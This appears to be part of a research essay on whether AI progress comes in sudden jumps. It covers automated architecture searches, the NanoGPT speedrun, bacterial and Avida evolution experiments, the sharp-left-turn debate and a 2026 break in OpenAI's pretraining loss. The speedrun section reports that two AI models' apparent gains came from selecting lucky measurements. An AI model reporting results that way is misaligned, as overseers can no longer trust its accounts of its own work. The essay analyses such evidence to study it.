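### How similar were the reruns?

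Xu and colleagues repeated the process twice with a different language model, producing 120 results each time. They call the two best-so-far curves similar because the areas under them differ by only 0.45%, but curves with equal areas can have very different shapes. Each rerun deviated from the average of the two by about 0.08 points on a three-point scale, so the reruns were typically about 0.16 points apart. Since their areas were almost equal, each must have been ahead for part of the run.

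The paper gives the best score at intervals for one of these reruns and for a third run in which the background reading had been compiled by an AI system instead of people.

| Results so far | Human-compiled reading | AI-compiled reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.352 | 2.353 |
| 40 | 2.352 | 2.353 |
| 60 | 2.352 | 2.451 |
| 80 | 2.352 | 2.550 |
| 100 | 2.352 | 2.550 |
| 120 | 2.516 | 2.550 |

The runs were level after 20 results and finished close together, but they reached their final scores at different times. The first stayed flat for at least 80 results and then gained 0.164 points. Such a plateau isn't unusual, since even in blind sampling the best of 100 candidates has a 20% chance of being among the first 20. These curves look more like the stepped curves of other searches than the straight line of cumulative discoveries.

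The gains at full size are also modest. The best of the five finalists beat DeltaNet's average score by 1.52 points on the tests used during the search but by only 0.25 on new ones. A single benchmark can move these averages a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a later human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it overall, and one test of yes-or-no questions accounted for 0.47 points of that gap.

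Results from small networks did not reliably predict which design would do best in larger ones. Of the 105 designs, the one with the highest test score at 20 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at 20 million. A developer relying on small-scale results could therefore see a leap that mostly disappears at a larger scale, or miss a design that does unusually well there.

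Most of the ideas weren't new, which may help explain the modest gains. A language model traced about 52% of the design components to human papers and 38% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed the other 10% as original. In the 105 successful designs, only 6.6% of the components were classed as original.

### A leap in retrieval

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) seems to offer a better example of a leap. The search used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with different assigned scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering or data compression. The agents took turns proposing changes to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent linear-attention design. In 80 iterations, they trained and scored 63 candidates with about 150 million parameters each. The best was Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN),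 from iteration 68.

GDN2 stores what it has read in a matrix. Each token supplies a key, which works like an address, and a value to store there. The network looks up what the matrix already holds at that address and corrects the matrix by the difference. CFDN adds a vector that contributes the same information to every lookup. For each token, the network then does the following:

1. Use the matrix and the vector together to predict the value, and measure the error δ.
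2. Correct the vector using part of that error.
3. Work out how much error remains.
4. Correct the matrix using the remaining error.

The remaining error is

$$\delta_{\text{rem}} = \left(1 - \frac{\rho\beta}{\kappa}\right)\delta$$

where ρ is a learned weight of at most 1/8, β is the average strength of the network's erase gate (between 0 and 1), and κ is a scaling factor near 1. At the start of training ρ is 1/128, so the vector absorbs less than 1% of the error. From the limits on these quantities, it can never absorb more than about 16%. The vector takes up information that is useful for every lookup, which leaves the matrix to store what is specific to each address.

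Four of the agents built this design in stages. One added the vector, another let the network learn the reference point for its addresses, and a third adjusted the size of the corrections. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but made common-sense reasoning and retrieval worse. In response, a fourth agent reversed the order, and that small edit produced the winning design.

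### What survived a fuller test?

During the search, CFDN's large advantage was in retrieval, which tests whether a network can find a fact planted in a long text. The other two measures barely changed. Lower perplexity means better text prediction.

| Measure | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity during the search | 12.21 | 11.90 |
| Common-sense accuracy during the search | 44.5% | 44.6% |
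| Retrieval during the search | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Full retrieval test, 150 million parameters | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| Full retrieval test, 1.3 billion parameters | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval from real documents, 1.3 billion parameters | 32.5% | 33.4% |
| Common-sense accuracy, 1.3 billion parameters | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| WikiText perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters | 16.05 | 15.74 |

The 21-point gain shrank to four points on the full test and to less than half a point at the larger size. To save time, the search gave the network the first token of the answer, then checked whether the network would predict each remaining token when shown the correct ones before it. The full test made the network write the answer itself.

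The simplest of the four retrieval tasks accounts for about 60% of the apparent leap. On that task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98% under the shortcut, compared with 25% for GDN2. When the networks had to write the answers, CFDN scored 1% and GDN2 scored 19%. CFDN had probably become very good at continuing an answer without becoming better at starting one. But some of the improvement was real. On a second task, with texts of about 2,000 tokens, the written-answer score rose from 46% to 81%.

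CFDN beat GDN2 in every category at 1.3 billion parameters, so the search found a useful improvement. But Liu and colleagues report only one trained model of each design, and 0.8 of the 1.9 points gained in common-sense accuracy came from the same yes-or-no benchmark that affected Gated DeltaNet. We also can't treat the whole rise in the search's retrieval score as one jump, because there were several intermediate versions between the two designs being compared.

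The researchers also ran the search without some of its features. Without scientific backgrounds, the best design appeared at iteration 22 and scored about half as high as CFDN overall. Liu and colleagues conclude that diverse backgrounds help a search escape local minima. But they ran each version only once, so chance could also explain the timing. If candidates didn't improve during the search, the best of 80 would come at iteration 68 or later about 16% of the time, and at iteration 22 or earlier about 28% of the time.

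### The NanoGPT speedrun

These automated searches are short, and few have repeats. The NanoGPT speedrun has a much longer history, although people did most of the searching. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The code for each record is published, and the next contestant can build on it. The speedrun is therefore an outer loop in which people, and lately agents, propose changes to the architecture, optimizer and software.

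METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The table shows the five largest gains, based on the times in Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the competition's code repository. The last column gives each gain's share of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply.

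| Record | Main change | Minutes | Time saved | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, normalized attention inputs and other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 32% | 11% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate and a better way to encode word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 30% | 10% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 30% | 10% |
| 9 | Extra connections that skip layers, and other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 24% | 8% |
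| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 21% | 7% |

Five of the 77 records produced nearly half of the progress, but none of them doubled the speed. These shares depend heavily on the scale used. If progress is measured in minutes saved, records 2 to 5 account for 68% of it, and FlexAttention for only 5%.

Progress was much less even over calendar time. According to the dates in *modded-nanogpt*, nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024. Then, in under seven weeks, the time fell from 31.4 minutes to 5.03, the twelfth record. That drop is over half of the total progress on the logarithmic scale. The burst probably reflects a surge of effort and known techniques that nobody had yet tried in the speedrun.

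In the later history of the NanoGPT speedrun, many small gains would look like one jump on a quarterly graph. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes the drop to 16 changes, each worth between half a second and four seconds.

### Where did the gains come from?

METR used a language model to help classify each record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun by a further factor of 1.6. Inventions supplied only about 14% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. They became more common later, when contestants had already used many of the known techniques.

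METR also rated how original each change was. Changes it rated shallow or moderate accounted for a 21-fold speedup, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for a further factor of about 1.5. The FlexAttention record, for example, mostly involved switching to a newly released library. Other people had already done the difficult work, so a 30% gain appeared in the speedrun all at once.

The competition's medium track, which uses a larger model, contains an even clearer case. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that most of the medium track's progress came from scaling up the small track's accumulated inventions, essentially in one go. Most of the other medium-track records were modest. This would have looked like a leap to someone watching only the medium track, though much of it was predictable from the small track. An outer loop can jump in the same way whenever it gains access to another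 group's results.

The size of a gain in the speedrun is also a poor measure of its importance elsewhere. Muon ranks only fifth in the table, so a forecaster looking for leaps in the speedrun's times would have had little reason to single it out. But developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other speedrun tricks work only at small scale.

The main limit of this history is that it leaves out failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. We know how many records there were but not how many attempts came between them, so we can't tell whether a long wait meant the problem was hard or few people were trying. The history also can't show how much the timing would vary if the same community started again.

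### What happens when agents take over?

Agents and people shared credit for four of the 77 records. METR found none of the four especially deep, but four is too few to tell whether agents differ from recent human contestants. One agent system discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without the human contestants noticing.

In July 2026, METR (2026) let six models work alone from the March 2026 record. Every model's best-so-far curve rose, but the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when the researchers retested the final programs, because those two models had only selected lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made small but real improvements. METR estimates that each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labor, and that the best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,000, which corresponds to a gain of just over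 1%.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) includes failed experiments, which are missing from the human history. The company's agents worked on a separate track that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer, initialization and related settings. In about 10,000 training runs, they lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. Claude's best result had been 3,100 steps in its first session and 3,040 in its second. The larger gain in the third session came after people had published better methods, which the agents adopted. When the company required the agents to test only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

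Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gave agents no internet access. The best agent in 153 runs with 18 models used Claude Fable 5 and cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with a human record of 2,600. It cut 280 steps in the first day and 284 in the next 7.7 days. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after 24 hours, so the published results favor lucky starts and don't show how much the timing of improvements varies.

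The strongest agents did differ in that they retested failed ideas after changing other parts of the recipe. One late retest saved 31 steps, about 5% of the best agent's total gain. Claude Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together, which lets a search cross a fitness valley in one proposal. The value of a change therefore depends on what the recipe already contains, and one improvement can suddenly make several old failures worth using. A forecaster who treats each idea's value as fixed will miss these gains, even if each is small.

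## What does biological evolution show about sudden advances?

Evolution by natural selection is the oldest search-based optimizer. People on both sides of the argument about sudden AI progress cite it, usually pointing to the rapid rise of humans. Laboratory evolution is a better starting point because researchers can measure each stage and rerun parts of the history, whereas the rise of humans happened only once and left a patchy record.

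### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows 100-fold over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. To measure fitness, they grow evolved bacteria alongside the ancestor and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

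Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports that fitness rose in steps for about the first 2,000 generations, when single mutations brought large benefits. After that, the gains became smaller. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe the average over the whole experiment with a power law, where *t* is the number of generations:

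$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

Under this formula, fitness rises by 46% over the first 10,000 generations but by only 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Growth keeps slowing, but fitness has no upper limit. Under a rival formula, the hyperbolic model, fitness levels off at 1.70.

Researchers fitted a power law and a hyperbolic model to only the first 20,000 generations. The power law accurately predicted the next 30,000, while the hyperbolic model predicted too little improvement. Lenski and colleagues then ran over 1,100 new competitions to test both formulas on later generations.

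| Generations | Measured gain | Power law | Hyperbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Whole period | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The power law did much better, although it also underestimated the gain over the whole period, by slightly more than chance would easily explain. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and a typical pair of populations differed from each other by only a few percent. As in the 100-stage search described earlier, many small gains added up to a predictable total.

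### Does the measure of fitness matter?

The shape of the curve could depend on how researchers define fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two definitions. One measures the evolved bacteria's lead over the ancestor per growth cycle, which here is a day. The other divides that lead by the number of generations the ancestor went through.

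The two measures can rank populations differently. Suppose population A doubles seven times in a day while its ancestor, growing beside it, doubles five times, and population B doubles six times while its ancestor doubles 4.2 times. A has the larger lead per day (2 doublings compared with 1.8), but B has the larger lead per ancestral generation (43% compared with 40%).

When Fink and Manhart reanalyzed Lenski's data, the two measures of fitness ranked the populations differently at almost every time point and gave different populations as the fittest overall. The power law fitted better than the hyperbolic model under both measures, but only slightly. Using the measure per generation, the power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbolic model 68.2%. The case that fitness can increase without limit therefore rests more on the power law's successful predictions than on its fit.

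Fink and Manhart also constructed a hypothetical population whose fitness plateaus by one measure but keeps rising by the other. This can happen if the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells from the same food, which leaves the ancestor less time to grow when they share a flask. So the choice of denominator in a score can produce an apparent plateau or acceleration, even when both measures are reasonable and use the same data.

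### A second food

The medium also contains about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, so the citrate went unused for over 30,000 generations. Shortly before generation 31,500, some cells in one population began to use it weakly. By generation 33,000, their descendants used it well and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had gained the ability by generation 66,000.

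The table of later fitness gains leaves out this population and two others because the usual test no longer works on them, so the smooth, predictable curve excludes the experiment's most dramatic advance. One of the twelve populations gained the ability, so the true chance of a population gaining it within 66,000 generations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

The first step was a DNA duplication that placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this duplication improved fitness by only 2.2% when it arose. The population expanded only after further mutations, including one that let cells recover the molecules they exchange for citrate. Weak citrate use preceded strong use by about 1,500 generations, or seven and a half months.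 A researcher who measured only population size would have seen a jump, but one who tested for citrate use in rare cells could have anticipated the expansion.

The ability to grow on citrate was still far from perfect. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the 2020 follow-up, describes populations that lived on citrate alone for 2,500 generations. They improved quickly but still had many dying cells.

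### Replaying the experiment

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution depends on accidents of history, such as the order in which mutations appear. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) recounts that he imagined replaying life's history to see whether the same organisms would evolve, but thought nobody could do the experiment. Researchers can do a small version of it with frozen bacteria.

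In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) used this approach to test two explanations for the long wait. If citrate use needed only one extremely rare mutation, the ancestor should be as likely to evolve it as later bacteria. If it also depended on earlier mutations, later bacteria should evolve it more often. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. In the replays that Leon and colleagues review, no strain from before generation 20,000 evolved citrate use.

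Leon and colleagues then inserted the active transporter gene into the ancestor and 23 later strains. The gene probably gave the ancestor a benefit of about 1%, although the evidence for this is weak. The researchers had expected it to become more useful over time, but it harmed 11 of the later strains, five of them by more than 20%, and clearly helped only four. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) attributes part of the later recovery to metabolic changes that made citrate useful, which arose as the bacteria adapted to another food, acetate.

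If the first step already helped the ancestor, it is surprising that no early population took it. Leon and colleagues attribute this to competition. A lineage with a 2% advantage gains one extra doubling on its rivals every 50 generations, and one with a 10% advantage does so every ten. Larger improvements were common early on, so the faster lineages would have eliminated any weak citrate users before a second mutation could make the ability valuable. By generation 31,500, ordinary progress had slowed enough for weak citrate users to survive.

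While large gains are easy to find, an outer loop that always builds on its best candidate will likewise discard a variant that gains only 1% now but could lead to something much better. Such variants are more likely to be kept once the large gains run out. A slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a search has finished, and it might even make an unusual advance more likely. Keeping an archive of variants, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, should make a loop less likely to lose the promising ones.

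The long wait also depended on the selection conditions. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) questions what the single success shows about chance in evolution. Their group had earlier obtained bacteria that could use citrate much faster by selecting directly for growth on it. So the replays show that the ability depended on history under Lenski's conditions, but not that evolution can rarely find it.

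### The last mutation in Avida

Researchers working with bacteria can test only the samples they froze. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) could record every ancestor because they used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself.

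Programs ran faster if they performed logical operations on their inputs. The simplest of the nine operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match, and a program got no speedup for EQU unless every bit of its output was correct.

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
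|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million in the first row. The simpler operations mattered because programs could reuse parts of them. No particular simpler operation was necessary, since for each one, some populations evolved EQU without it.

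After long preparation, the last step to EQU was short. In 19 of the 23 successful populations in the first row, the first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. In the lineage the researchers traced most closely, EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, nearly all of which were already in place. The final mutation added the 32-fold reward but destroyed a simpler operation worth a factor of four, so the program's total reward rose eightfold. The mutation just before it had cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so a loop that rejected every harmful change would have missed this route.

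Rewarding partial progress therefore made EQU reachable, but its arrival still wasn't gradual. Before it appeared, programs could typically perform seven of the eight simpler operations, which would have given an observer some warning. But the number of mutational steps before EQU ranged from 51 to 721 in the successful populations, and over half of the populations never evolved it in the time allowed. The experiment also didn't test partial credit for EQU itself, such as a small reward for each correct bit, which might have split the last jump into smaller ones.

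### The argument from humans

Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans developed science, cities and spacecraft. If a fairly small evolutionary change produced such a vast gain in capability, a small change in training might do the same for AI. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "sharp left turn" for a feared transition in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods that had kept its behavior acceptable stop working.

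In this argument, evolution is an outer loop and the learning a brain does in one lifetime is the inner loop. The outer loop changed the brain a little, and the inner loop then gained capabilities far faster than evolution ever had. The usual version puts gradient training in evolution's place. It implies a jump under either search or gradient training if the system being optimized starts to improve by its own faster process, so it doesn't imply that search will produce more discontinuous jumps.

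Quintin Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the gain came from culture. When animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, but human culture let some of it survive. By his rough figures, if only one ten-thousandth of a brain's 1.2 billion learning updates reaches the next generation, culture preserves the equivalent of 120,000 updates in the time evolution makes one. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly while what humans could do with them changed abruptly.

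Pope argues that AI training has no waste on this scale to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

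### Outer loops that forget

Pope's reply is more convincing for ordinary training than for outer loops. He accepts that a two-level process "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" if it deleted each learner after training and the learners then became able to build on one another's progress. He considers this an absurd way to develop AI, but autoresearch partly fits the description, since it discards each trained network and keeps only changes to the training script.

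However, the potential jump is much smaller than the human one. Putting all the training from Karpathy's 700 experiments into one network would have given it at most 700 times as much training as each network received. Developers already get the same benefit by training one network for longer. The loop also passes on some knowledge through its code, and the language model that proposes the changes has learned from centuries of human writing.

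Some critics object that other animals also pass on information outside their genes, for example by imitation. Pope replies that those channels are already full, so they give each generation a fixed advantage instead of a growing one. The difference is easier to see in a simple model. Suppose each generation discovers an amount *L*, and a share *r* of what the previous generation knew survives. The stock of knowledge then settles at

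$$K = \frac{L}{1-r}$$

The eventual level is 10*L* when *r* = 0.90, 20*L* when *r* = 0.95, and 100*L* when *r* = 0.99. A modest improvement in teaching or memory can therefore raise that level tenfold, even if nobody gets better at discovering things.

This looks like a leap when plotted against retention, but the knowledge still takes time to accumulate. If *r* rose suddenly from 0.90 to 0.99, the stock of knowledge would take 69 generations to get halfway to its new level. For humans, that is about 1,400 years, which spans many lifetimes but would look instantaneous in the fossil record. An automated loop with five-minute rounds would reach that point in under six hours.

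The share of findings that later rounds keep and use could therefore be an important warning sign in an outer loop. Current program searches seem to have plenty of room to improve retention, since models often put deleted lines back in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected. *Hyperagents* carried improvement procedures over from one task to another, which is a small example of what better retention could do. But the model assumes that discoveries stay useful and that *L* is constant. If discoveries get harder to make, better retention will bring a smaller gain.

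### How far does Pope's reply reach?

Pope goes further, arguing that evolution gives no evidence about AI once we understand why humans advanced so quickly and see that AI development lacks that cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that skeptics don't apply this standard of evidence elsewhere. The objection has some merit, because Pope's account of prehistory could be wrong or incomplete. If we are 80% confident in it, the human case should still affect our forecast a little. But we can use the mechanism he describes to work out where a similar advance might happen, which we couldn't do just from knowing that humans advanced quickly.

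Another version of the argument compares evolution to programmers instead of gradient training. A comment on that response rejects this version too, because programmers' reasons for choosing an optimizer are nothing like the causes that shape evolution. This objection is good when people make the choices, but weaker for an automated loop that keeps whatever scores higher. That rule is much closer to natural selection, although a language model's proposals are far less random than mutations.

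Readers of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also discussed whether AI could advance suddenly by teaching itself. One pointed out that AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, went from nothing to superhuman play in days, and that the gain might be just as abrupt if someone found a stable way for general systems to keep teaching themselves. Another saw no reason to expect more sudden jumps from self-teaching than from other advances. A third noted that a system can teach itself only where it can judge results better than it can produce them, as in games and mathematics. The same limit applies to an outer loop, which can accumulate only the real improvements that its evaluator can detect.

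### Was evolution selecting for the right thing?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, explains the human leap differently. Natural selection favored individuals who left more descendants, and the ability to accumulate knowledge may have done little for the first individuals who had a bit of it, since teaching is useless without someone able to learn. So for most of its history, evolution wasn't selecting for this ability, though it eventually made humans enormously powerful. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should notice and improve even a crude version, and progress should be more continuous.

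The experiments support the idea that the target of selection affects whether and when an ability evolves. Selecting directly for growth on citrate produced citrate users much sooner than Lenski's flasks did, and Avida populations evolved EQU only when simpler operations also earned rewards. For outer loops, the argument implies that abilities included in the score should usually emerge more gradually than abilities left out of it. For example, if a loop selects agents for fixing software bugs, their skill at planning long projects might also improve, without anyone measuring it, until it becomes good enough to matter. The bug-fixing score could rise smoothly throughout.

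Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who examined Christiano's argument, questions whether people will select for the right things either. A whole field can overlook a powerful idea, as when researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after an influential critique in 1969. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills generalize. Ngo's rough and openly speculative estimate was a 30% chance that people will continually pursue simple changes that make AI much more useful.

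Overlooking an idea for a long time can also make the eventual jump larger. If a new idea makes better use of computing power, and computing power has grown a hundredfold while everyone ignored the idea, its first full-scale use will have a much greater effect than it would have earlier. Automated loops might shorten such delays by testing ideas that people dismiss. But a loop with a fixed scoring rule and a fixed list of permitted changes can miss such an idea for as long as it runs.

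### The path or the landscape?

Ngo also asks whether the human leap came from the path evolution happened to take or from the landscape itself, meaning how useful each possible mind would be. In a thought experiment, monkeys are bred for progress toward a technological civilization. If they improved steadily, the suddenness of the human case came mostly from what natural selection had been favoring. If they made little progress until memory, social skills and language were all good enough, and then advanced rapidly, the leap came from the landscape, and other breeders would also see a sudden advance. Ngo leaned slightly toward the landscape explanation.

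The choice of outer loop depends partly on whether the search path or the landscape causes the jumps. If the path causes them, developers can avoid some by scoring intermediate skills or keeping an archive of stepping stones. If the landscape causes them, those measures may change when a jump comes, but both gradient training and search could still encounter it. The formula for accumulated knowledge is one example of a steep landscape, because the stock rises sharply as *r* approaches 1, regardless of how the learners reached that value.

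In Avida, rewards for simpler operations determined whether populations could evolve the logic operation EQU, but the final step still changed the reward abruptly. In the E. coli experiment, history and competition affected when the bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate, while the amount of food available made strong use much more valuable than weak use. Neither experiment compared search with gradient training, so neither shows how much of the suddenness would remain under a different optimizer.

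Researchers can rerun an outer loop with a different target, which they can't do with human evolution. They could give the same task to search and to gradient training, vary which intermediate skills earn a reward, and track those skills separately from the final score. If a jump shrinks or disappears when the rewards change, that would suggest that the path caused it. If the jump appears at the same level of underlying skill under every reward and with both optimizers, the landscape is the better explanation.

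## Did AI-assisted research cause a break in the 2026 trends?

Nobody can rerun an AI company's research with a different target or optimizer, but we can use the models it releases to track how fast it advanced. Research on training methods is itself an outer-loop search, because researchers test changes to the training recipe and combine the ones that help in the next large model. AI agents now propose a growing share of these changes. If agents speed up this search or find larger improvements, the effect should eventually be visible in the finished models.

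### Should research advance in jumps?

One argument for expecting jumps is that technology advances through discrete discoveries, whereas gradient descent and evolution mostly improve things gradually. A research team gets no benefit from an idea until someone thinks of it, and can get most of the benefit soon afterward.

A modern training recipe combines many discoveries, and their total effect can rise smoothly. Suppose a company's discoveries arrive independently and triple its training efficiency in an average year. If that takes four discoveries a year, each worth 32%, chance alone makes the number of discoveries vary by about 50% from year to year. If it takes 100, each worth 1.1%, the variation is only 10%. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reports a similar assumption by the economist Michael Webb, that each discovery shrinks transistors by the same percentage,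 however small they already are. A steady flow of discoveries then produces steady exponential progress. Real research probably falls between these cases. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, five of the 77 records supplied nearly half of the progress.

Even if researchers make discoveries at a steady rate, the improvements can reach users in steps. A company that trains a new base model once a year releases a year's worth of discoveries at once. Some discoveries also become more valuable as training runs grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. Researchers could find such a design early and get most of the benefit years later.

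Faster research should therefore look different from a jump when plotted against calendar time. If agents double the rate of discoveries, the slope doubles, but no single discovery is larger. A jump requires an unusually large discovery, a backlog of smaller ones or a sudden increase in scale.

### Thirteen models and two lines

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this measure as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. If a model is given "I really like" and the actual next word is "chocolate", its loss on that word is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's overall loss, or log-perplexity, is the average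 over all the tokens in the test. OpenAI's test is a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 60%, a year at the old rate would raise that to 61%, and a year at the new rate to 70%. The steeper line falls by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

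The fit uses two lines that meet at the break, so it can only describe a change of slope. In a single jump, the loss would drop at once and then resume its old, slow decline. The fit doesn't allow for such a drop, so it can't rule one out alone. Better evidence for a change of slope is that the improvement continued across several releases. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, has an even lower loss.

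The exact date of the break and the steepness of the trend after it are much less certain. The fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and a date from only 13 models. At least four of them came out before the break, so the steeper line rests on at most nine points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put the new speed at four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how the trend is fitted.

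The points may not all represent separate training runs, either. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of the company's models as modifications of one another, built on fewer base models. If a late-2025 release reused an older base, its point places an old training run at a recent date. That would flatten the first line and make the later improvement look more abrupt.

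GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out after the break. Part of the improvement since February therefore only brought newer models back to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a bigger one. A curve of the lowest loss to date would stay roughly flat from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 and start its steep fall later than the fitted break.

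Measurement problems could also have changed the shape of the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. The blog doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test set also contains only code, so training on a larger share of code could lower this loss more than it improves the model in general.

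### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations for the break make different predictions, although more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Later models | Loss at a fixed amount of training compute | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | The fast decline continues, or steepens as agents improve | Keeps falling faster than before | Those with similar agents speed up too |
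| More compute | The decline stays fast only while compute grows unusually fast | Stays on its old trend | Each speeds up when it scales up |
| Delayed human work | The decline slows once the backlog runs out | Drops for a while, then returns to its old trend | No break without a similar delay |

Raschka asked for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. That graph would test the second explanation directly, because extra compute alone would move models further along the old curve. It would be less useful for distinguishing human ideas from AI ideas, because both reduce the loss at a fixed amount of compute. To tell those apart, we would need to know how long the faster decline lasts and who produced the ideas.

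In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues that delayed human work could explain any break in the trends. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated human work and then used spare computing power for a few larger runs. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which was enough time for the largest training runs, since outside estimates put those at three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis.

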